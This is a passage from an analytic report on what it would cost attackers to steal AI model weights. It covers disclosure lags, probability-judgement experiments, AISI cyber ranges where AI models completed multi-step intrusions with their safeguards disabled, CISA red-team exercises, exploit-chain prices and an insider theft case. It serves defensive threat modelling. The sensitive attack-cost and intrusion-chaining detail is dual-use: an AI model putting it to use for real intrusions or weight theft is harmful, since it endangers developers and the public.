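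Early announcements can also understate the damage. Fireworks first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, then a month later reported some impact on them. The software company Notion, another customer, at first believed that the incident affected only synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned it about real customer records, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Investigators find things in stages, so such revisions need not suggest dishonesty. But a company's statement that it has found no evidence of weight theft is weak evidence that none occurred if made in the first week after a break-in, and not much stronger later if the company's records from the time have expired.

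The gap in public reporting could reflect undisclosed thefts, successful defence, or attackers' preference for easier targets, so it does not show that leading developers have already lost their weights. The published cases also cannot be used to estimate what share of thefts require a chained intrusion, because companies and journalists report long, unusual intrusions more readily than an employee taking a file.

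Security testers have less reason than thieves to hide a successful intrusion. According to thezvi's *AI #192*, a red team got into Anthropic's internal Slack workspace in October 2026 by exploiting flaws at outside companies. Messages can show an intruder who has access to what, as the emails stolen from Microsoft did, but the testers would still have had to get from Slack to the model weights.

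## Experiments on multi-step attacks and on judging combined risk

Experiments let researchers count failed attacks as well as successful ones, which they can't do from the public record of incidents. Psychologists have also tested how well people estimate the chance of combined events, which is relevant because RAND relied on its experts' judgement to account for combinations of vectors.

### Betting on one draw or on seven

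In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. The best-known version uses a bag of red and white marbles, and each marble goes back after it is drawn.

| Bet | What wins | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | Red, from a bag that is 50 percent red | 0.50 |
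| All of seven draws | Red every time, from a bag that is 90 percent red | 0.48 |
| Any of seven draws | Red at least once, from a bag that is 10 percent red | 0.52 |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven. Both times they picked the bet less likely to win. They seem to have started from the chance of drawing one red marble, 90 or 10 percent, and adjusted too little. Bar-Hillel concluded that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will.

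Somebody with this bias would overestimate the chance that a single long route to the weights succeeds, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many routes does. In the earlier invented example, a guess that stayed near each step's 0.5 chance would be too high for one route (0.125) and too low for ten (0.74). A real network has many long routes, so the two errors would partly cancel out, and it's hard to say which would be larger.

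The bets show the direction of the bias but not its size. The chances of winning the two bets in each pair differ by only about two percentage points, so even a small misjudgement could reverse someone's choice.

Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often make the cruder mistake of rating "A or B" as less likely than A or B alone, even though it cannot be less likely than either one. The pattern of errors looked more like averaging, and it did not come from misreading "or" as "one but not both". Someone who averages a route with a 0.6 chance of success and another with a 0.1 chance gets 0.35, so learning about the second route would make him less worried.

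### Causes missing from a fault tree

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how leaving causes out of a diagram affects people's estimates. They gave people a fault tree for a car that fails to start and asked what share of failures belonged under each branch. The full tree had six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Other groups saw a tree with three of the specific branches missing.

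People who saw the full tree put about 8 percent of failures under "all other problems". By their estimates, that branch should have risen to 47 percent in one shortened tree and 61 percent in the other, because it now also had to cover the missing causes. People who saw the shortened trees put only 14 and 23 percent there, and gave most of the missing causes' share to the branches they could see. Experienced car mechanics made much the same mistake.

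The researchers also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. RAND's second catalogue gave seduction its own entry, which may lead readers to take human intelligence a little more seriously, although the number of entries doesn't change the risk.

### How far this applies to security experts

None of these experiments tested security experts. Bar-Hillel's participants had an easier task than experts in one respect, because they knew the exact probability of every draw and only had to combine the probabilities. An expert can use an attack tree or an attack graph for that calculation.

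Neither corrects an omission, and the mechanics' answers suggest that professional experience does little to stop people from trusting an incomplete tree too much. The finding about missing branches therefore probably carries over better than the one about bets. A mixed panel like RAND's should help, since one member may notice what another forgot. But the car experiment gives no reason to think that experts will allow enough for what they have all forgotten.

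### A simulated attack of 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how much of an intrusion AI models can complete on their own. It uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In one range, The Last Ones, the model has to take sensitive data from a company's protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones, and a model can use up to 100 million tokens per run, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

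AISI built the range because ordinary hacking challenges test one skill at a time. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

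| Model | Month of report | Runs finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |

With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, so the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview may be smaller than it appears in the table. However, the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version never finished it.

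### Small gains on a long route

Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and that a run ends at the first failed step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the model finishes with probability

P(finish) = p³²

| Success per step | Runs finished |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

To go from finishing a 32-step attack in 30 percent of runs to finishing it in 60 percent, the model needs to raise its success rate at each step by only about two percentage points, from 96.3 to 98.4 percent. Small gains have this effect because they multiply across steps. If every step becomes 1 percent more likely to succeed, a one-step attack becomes 1 percent more likely to succeed and a 32-step attack 37 percent more likely. An expert who rated the steps from 1 to 5 would give 96.3 and 98.4 percent the same score and miss that the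 share of finished runs had doubled.

The real steps were probably not equally hard. If the chance of success were 96.3 percent at every step, an average run would complete about 18 steps and an average failed run about 12. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18. The same formula predicts that a model averaging 16 steps, like Opus 4.6, would finish about two runs in ten, but Opus 4.6 finished none. Both results suggest that the early steps were fairly easy for the models and that a later part was much harder.

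In the extreme case, 31 steps always succeed and one succeeds 30 percent of the time. The model again finishes 30 percent of runs, but getting better at the 31 easy steps would not raise that rate. A defender would want to know which case applies, because in the extreme case one hard step provides all the protection.

### What retries do to the calculation

The models could also try again after a failure, so 96.3 percent can't be their success rate for a single try. If a model could make five independent tries at each step, it would need to succeed on only 48 percent of tries to finish 30 percent of runs, and on 56 percent to finish 60 percent. A model that fails on about half its tries can therefore complete a very long route, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the token limit and expected it to do better with a higher one.

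The Last Ones has no active defenders and little defensive software, so a model could retry failed steps without penalty, even if it set off an alarm. If each failed try instead carried a 5 percent chance that somebody noticed and shut the model out, the share of finished runs would fall from 30 percent to about 7 percent, assuming five tries per step and a 48 percent chance of success per try. Over 32 steps, the model would fail so often that even fairly poor monitoring would catch it most of the time.

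The range also starts after the break-in, when the model already has access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks given that access, but that the results did not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

### A harder range without a planted route

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than most test networks do. Its corporate, management and research systems have separate login domains, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and security software runs on the machines. The model must gain administrator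 control of the research systems.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody had deliberately planted a route for the models to find. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, but the result is far above April's three in ten.

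A typical successful run was also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in tokens, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both costs are well below the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur. In 2024, RAND's experts gave amateurs a score of only 2 for expanding illegitimate access, and RAND did not include that vector among the seven it thought could change very rapidly.

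An amateur couldn't simply repeat the test, though, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the cost of the tokens doesn't include the skill needed to get a foothold and set up the agents. The safeguards may be a temporary obstacle, since Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects openly downloadable models with similar hacking abilities in 2027.

The models also began closer to their goal than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router in the range let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, though they had no login credentials. AISI plans to fix this and to test future models from both outside and inside the network. The error makes the result weaker evidence about complete intrusions. It also illustrates the problem with attack graphs, because even the specialists who designed this small network from scratch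 were wrong about which machines could reach which.

Some of the missing defences matter more than the router. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in credential protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh cautioned that the results don't show a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

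A thief who controlled the research systems would have done most of what is needed to steal model weights, but would still have to get the weights out. Neither range tested whether a model could move terabytes past a strict limit on outgoing data.

### Scores on single tasks and on whole routes

Tests of single tasks gave little warning of the difference between the OpenAI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives their average success on separate challenges:

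| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The two models' results in the first row are almost equal, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, while the other model completed every run that wasn't cut short. This may be partly because the chance of failure compounds over many steps. If a route needed ten independent tasks of the second kind, a model with 85 percent success per task would finish about 20 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished, so it probably also lacked something that the separate challenges didn't test. Help Net Security describes the successful models forming hypotheses, running experiments and combining what they learned from different systems.

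Earlier, much less capable AI agents also did better on single tasks than on long routes. *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (Help Net Security, 2025) reports on a contest that the training company Hack The Box ran in April 2025. Teams of AI agents solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and kept pace with 403 human teams on them, but did far worse than people on the final multi-step challenges. The figures come from Hack The Box itself, which sells a product for testing such agents. By December 2026, multi-step attacks no longer reliably stopped the best models, at least in a network without defenders.

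The bottom row of Irregular's table is therefore the most reassuring for a developer with a good security team. GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, and Irregular found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. Irregular works for AI developers, and its challenges are not a sample of real monitoring systems, so 52 percent is not a reliable estimate of the chance of escaping detection.

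### Red teams in live organisations

CISA runs red-team exercises against real organisations and has published detailed accounts of a few. Its human attackers have to get in before they can do anything else, and they try to stay hidden from staff who might notice them.

| Target | Weaknesses the team combined | How far it got | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organisation, 2022 | Phished employees, a badly configured server, forged credentials | Workstations connected to sensitive systems, but not the systems themselves | Nothing |
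| Federal agency, 2023 | An unpatched web server; separately, phished employees and unprotected administrator credentials | The agency's whole Windows network and a partner organisation | Nothing for about five months |
| Infrastructure organisation, reported in 2024 | A backdoor left over from an earlier security test, then weak barriers inside the network | The whole Windows network and several sensitive systems | Early signs, but they were slow to act |

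In the federal exercise, the team used the web server to gain complete control of one part of the network but got no credentials for the Windows part. The team was already trying to get in by phishing too, and that succeeded. A defender who had seen only the first attack might have concluded, correctly, that the separation between the two parts had held, but that separation didn't stop the phishing. Even after CISA told a few trusted people at the agency about the unpatched server, the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch.

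In the exercise that CISA reported in 2024, a technical control stopped the team's phishing, and the team then found the forgotten backdoor that a previous tester had left. Few people would include such a backdoor in an attack tree, and the car experiment suggests they wouldn't notice the omission.

CISA selects exercises to publish for the lessons they teach, so the failures they describe may be worse than usual. None of the targets was an AI developer. The durations also aren't comparable with AISI's. The 15 hours on Zero Energy cover a noisy attack from a favourable position, while the five months at the federal agency cover a quiet attack, including the break-in and a long stay afterwards.

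All three organisations in the exercises had defenders, yet the team at the 2022 target went unnoticed even when it deliberately tried to provoke a response. This weakens one reassuring argument about the ranges, that AI agents would fail against a real company because it has defenders. An AI agent would probably make more noise than CISA's specialists, but that would help only if the defenders reacted to it.

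Still, the 2022 team didn't reach its final targets. A request for a second login factor kept it out of one sensitive system, even though it already controlled workstations throughout the organisation. It ran out of time before it could carry out a plan to reach another sensitive system.

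## Exploit-chain prices as evidence of attack cost

Market prices for software exploits give some idea of what an intruder would have to pay for tools, which experiments on how often an attack works can't show. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Brokers buy exploits for zero-days from the people who write them and resell them, mostly to governments, without telling the software's maker about the flaw. Some brokers offer several million dollars for the means to take over a phone, but such an offer may not equal the cost of getting past the phone's security.

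### Why a phone takes several exploits

A modern phone runs each app in a *sandbox*, which isolates the app from the rest of the system. Browsers do the same with code from web pages. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a messaging app can therefore run his own code only inside that app's sandbox. He needs a second exploit to get out, often a third to control the core of the operating system, and another to keep his access after the phone restarts. Several exploits that together take over a device form an *exploit chain*. A *zero-click* chain works without any action by the phone's owner, while a *one-click* chain works only if she does something, such as open a link.

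Most buyers want control of the phone and have little use for a program confined to a sandbox. Apple (2025) pays people who report flaws in its software, and it pays much more for chains that go further. For an attack through the browser, it pays up to $300,000 for running code and escaping the sandbox, and up to $1 million if the chain continues until the researcher can run any program with any permissions.

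The broker Zerodium used to offer up to $500,000 each for a flaw in Android's Chrome browser and a flaw that extends an intruder's access, according to The Register (2019). In September 2019 it began offering $2.5 million for a complete Android chain, two and a half times the combined price of the two parts. But the complete chain also had to be zero-click and survive a restart, so some of the difference was payment for extra work.

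Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack fully patched devices for prizes, allows a closer comparison. According to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, attacks on a single router or storage device earned at most $25,000 in one 2024 contest. Chains through both kinds of device earned $50,000 and $100,000, which is one to two times the combined maximum for attacking each separately. The organisers set these prizes, so the amounts are only a rough guide to what a buyer would pay.

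The seller of a finished chain has also made its parts work together. If each of four exploits works 90 percent of the time, the chain works only about 66 percent. Zerodium's prices depended on how reliable and how complete the chain was.

A buyer who already has three of the four exploits in a chain might pay nearly the price of the whole chain for the last one, while a buyer with none might pay very little for it.

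### Offers, rewards and sales

A price list shows the most that a broker says it will pay, but it doesn't show that anyone received the money. Fortune (2016), CERT-EU (2019), SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* and Paganini's *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (2023) reported brokers' offers over several years. Apple's figures are rewards that it pays as a defender so that it can fix the flaws.

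| Date | Buyer | What it wanted | Maximum | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone chain, for about six weeks only | $1 million | SecurityWeek |
| 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone chain | $1.5 million | Fortune |
| 2019 | Zerodium | Zero-click Android chain | $2.5 million | CERT-EU |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | Zero-click iPhone or Android chain | $3 million | SecurityWeek |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android chain | $20 million | Paganini |
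| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click iPhone chain | $7 million | SecurityWeek |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click chain sent by text message | $9 million | SecurityWeek |
| 2025 | Apple (reward) | Zero-click iPhone chain | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | Apple |

Better security probably explains part of the rise. In 2016 Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said that advanced iPhone exploits were about 7.5 times as hard to achieve as Android ones. By 2019 his company was offering more for Android exploits than for iPhone ones, and he told Security Affairs that the security teams at Google and Samsung had made full chains very hard to develop. But Schneier, in *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, attributed an increase to growing demand as well as difficulty. A price can double because a phone is harder to break into or because another government wants to break into it, and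 a price list doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The $20 million offer is especially hard to interpret. Operation Zero is a Russian broker that says it sells only to customers outside NATO countries, and CPO Magazine notes that it may never have meant to pay close to the maximum. Its head, Sergey Zelenyuk, told SecurityWeek that rivals were probably paying more than the prices on their outdated public lists. He has an interest in saying so, but *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) offers some earlier support. It reprints a passage in which one research firm puts its own prices at three to five times those on Zerodium's list.

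Defenders pay much less than the top rewards they advertise. Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each, and its announcement mentions several individual rewards of $500,000. According to SecurityWeek, Apple told reporters that a $5 million payment was possible but unlikely.

TrendAI, a unit of the security company Trend Micro that runs Pwn2Own, found that the broker Crowdfense offered about 20 to 40 times more for phone exploit chains than Pwn2Own awarded in prizes. The broker pays extra because the flaw stays secret and its customers can use it, so the price gap doesn't show that its chains are 20 times harder to build.

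### What Peter Williams earned

In one of the few exploit sales to reach court, Peter Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing at least eight exploit components from his employer, Trenchant, and selling them to a Russian broker. Trenchant makes hacking tools for the United States and a few allies. Williams was a manager there and became general manager in 2024. The court documents don't identify the broker, but MeriTalk reports that the US Treasury later said Operation Zero had acquired the tools.

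Zetter (2025), in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*, reports the terms of three contracts, based on facts Williams admitted. The first, in 2022, was for about $240,000. In December 2023 he signed another for $2 million, which matched an offer the broker had advertised that September. The third, in June 2025, was for $500,000, with $300,000 due first and the rest in two later payments.

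Williams received $1.3 million from contracts worth about $4 million in total, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The broker paid part of the money after checking that the code worked and the rest only if it kept working. Williams also agreed to provide support for $10,000 a month. An exploit's full price can therefore include what is in effect a guarantee, with part of the payment lost to the seller if the software's maker fixes the flaw.

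The $2 million contract is good evidence that at least one advertised price was more than publicity. It is weaker evidence of what brokers end up paying, since Williams received less for all eight components combined than that one contract was worth.

The tools were worth far more to Trenchant. Williams told the FBI that two of them alone were worth about $35 million, and prosecutors asked the court to make him repay that sum. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* reports that the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to repay. None of these figures is the cost of developing the tools. Trenchant could sell one tool to several governments, so its loss could exceed the development cost, and Williams could accept almost any price because he had stolen the tools.

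### Prices against the attackers' budgets

RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 million for an OC3 operation, $10 million for OC4 and $1 billion for OC5. In 2024, Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain. At that price, a chain would cost far more than an OC3 budget and take at least half of an OC4 budget, while an OC5 operation could buy more than a hundred. If weights were accessible only through a fully updated iPhone, these prices would support the idea that a developer can keep out criminals but not states.

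Many other exploits cost much less. TrendAI's compilation of Crowdfense's prices includes these:

| Exploit | Offer | Share of an OC3 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attack on a Cisco or Fortinet device | $100,000 | 10% |
| Gaining higher permissions on Windows or Linux | $100,000 | 10% |
| Remote attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail server | $250,000 | 25% |
| Escape from a VMware or Hyper-V virtual machine | $500,000 | 50% |
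| Zero-click iPhone chain | $5–7 million | 500–700% |

TrendAI argues that exploits for routers, firewalls and similar devices are underpriced for the access they give. A criminal group that could not afford the iPhone chain could buy a firewall exploit and have $900,000 left. TrendAI sells security products, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Volt Typhoon's use of such devices fits its argument.

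Exploits for flaws that already have a patch are even cheaper. Trend Micro found that buyers on criminal forums typically offered about $2,000 for them, and over $10,000 for zero-days. A $2,000 exploit is well within OC2's $10,000 budget, but it only works if the target hasn't installed the patch.

These comparisons are rough because a broker's offer is what the seller gets, and the broker's customers may pay a different price. A broker adds a margin, but it can also sell the same exploit several times. Also, not every broker will deal with criminals.

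### How long an exploit lasts

An exploit loses much of its value when the software's maker fixes the flaw, so its cost depends on how long it works. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND report by Ablon and Bogart, studied more than 200 zero-day flaws from 2002 to 2016, of which 40 percent were still publicly unknown, according to Federal Times. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. About a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more, according to The Intercept (2017). Severe flaws did not disappear faster than minor ones, so a buyer couldn't easily tell how long a flaw would last.

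A chain stops working as soon as it loses any necessary part. Suppose that each flaw has the same chance of disappearing on any given day, with an average life of 6.9 years. This simple assumption predicts that 20 percent will last less than 18 months and 23 percent more than ten years, close to what Ablon and Bogart found. If the flaws in a chain disappear independently, then

average life of a chain = 6.9 years ÷ number of flaws

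A chain of three exploits would last 2.3 years on average and have about a 65 percent chance of still working after a year. An attacker with spare exploits can replace the broken part and keep the others. At these rates, an agency would need about seven new zero-days a year to maintain a stock of fifty.

The data end in 2016, and phone exploits probably don't last as long now. ForkLog reports that faster updates from Apple and Google had shortened their useful life by the mid-2020s, which helped make Zerodium's public offers less attractive. One update can also close several flaws or block a whole method of attack, in which case a large stock of exploits would shrink much faster than the calculation suggests.

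Ablon and Bogart also found that developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days after the flaw was discovered. At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 a day, that work would cost $44,000, a small part of the highest prices. The rest covers the search for flaws, including failed searches, and any premium the buyer will pay for scarcity. Ablon and Bogart note that the buyer often sets the price, however long the work took. A modern phone chain takes more effort, and Apple says the spyware chains it observes cost millions of dollars to develop. Apple benefits when its phones appear expensive to attack, but its estimate is at least consistent with the brokers' offers.

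### The cost of one more attack

An agency that has already bought a chain for one target can reuse it against an AI developer, which is why RAND puts the *marginal cost* of one more attack far below the cost of the whole capability. A simple formula for it is:

marginal cost = running cost + (chance of exposure × cost of replacement)

Suppose a chain costs $5 million to replace, and each operation costs $50,000 to run and carries a 2 percent chance that the target discovers the chain and the software vendor fixes the flaws. One more attack then costs $150,000 on average, or 3 percent of the chain's price. An OC3 budget would cover that, but an OC3 group wouldn't have the chain.

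By the same formula, a developer can make itself a more expensive target by getting better at detecting attacks. If its security team had a 20 percent chance of discovering and reporting the chain, the marginal cost would be $1.05 million. An agency might then save its best exploits for less careful targets, or it might decide that a leading model's weights are worth the risk, since the formula leaves out the value of what it hopes to steal.

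Recent cases show that several groups can use the same chain. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* quotes Google's finding that, since at least November 2025, multiple spyware vendors and suspected state groups had used one iPhone chain in separate campaigns against targets in four countries. Another set of iPhone exploits, Coruna, first appeared in February 2025, when a customer of a spyware vendor used it. *Suspected US-Origin iPhone Exploit Kit Reached Russian Spies And Chinese Crypto Thieves* reports that a suspected Russian espionage group was using it by that summer and that it had spread to hundreds of fake Chinese websites by the end of the year.

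Coruna affects only phones with software from 2023 or earlier. The people running the fake websites probably paid much less than the first buyer, if they paid at all. A developer whose employees use outdated phones can't rely on the price of attacking up-to-date ones.

Williams recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, yet he went on to sell at least one more tool. The Treasury says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

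### Passwords, insiders and the rest of the route

The price of a $7 million phone exploit chain hardly matters if an intruder can get the same employee's messages by stealing her email password for almost nothing. Midnight Blizzard entered Microsoft by guessing a password, so better phone security would not have made that intrusion more expensive.

The Williams case shows how an insider's access can replace even a very difficult remote attack. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet. An outside group would have needed a way into that network, but Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive. When the company learned that a component had leaked, it put him in charge of the internal investigation, which concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network.

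He also earned more than $2.25 million from his job during the thefts, so paying people well isn't a complete defence against bribery. The $1.3 million the broker paid him for eight components is slightly more than an OC3 budget, but the first contract would have taken only a quarter of that budget. One case can't establish a going rate for insiders, but it shows that a person with access to extremely valuable secrets may sell them for a small fraction of their value to his employer.

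The price of a phone exploit chain excludes most of the work of stealing model weights. An engineer's phone may contain useful passwords and messages, but the intruder still has to reach the weight store and copy the files out. A $7 million price is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the cost of the theft, which may be higher because of the remaining steps or lower if the intruder doesn't need the phone.

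### What AI changes

Reports from 2026 suggest that the cost of the technical work is falling quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's Zero Energy range cost a median of $168, about one six-hundredth of Crowdfense's offer for a firewall exploit.

The two amounts are for different things, though. The $168 covers only the model's work in one simulated network, not the initial foothold, human labour or the removal of any weights. The broker's $100,000 is for an exploit that should work against many real customers of the same manufacturer. A successful run in Zero Energy doesn't produce an exploit that a buyer could use elsewhere.

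The success rate matters as much as the cost of each run. If a $168 run worked against a real developer one time in a thousand, and failures added no other expense, the average cost per success would be $168,000, still within an OC3 budget. But a thousand failed attempts would be hard to hide. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence that agents can combine flaws in a live system, but those flaws were in software that processed strangers' files, so we can infer little from them about the cost of a chain for a fully updated phone.

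AI can also help software makers find flaws, which would shorten the life of attackers' exploits. A three-part chain that costs $5 million and lasts 2.3 years costs about $2.2 million per year of use. If AI cut both the cost of building the chain and its lifespan to a tenth, the cost per year would stay the same. An agency that wants to watch hundreds of phones for years would gain nothing, but a thief who wants one copy of a model's weights may need a working chain for only a few days, and would pay $500,000 instead of $5 million.
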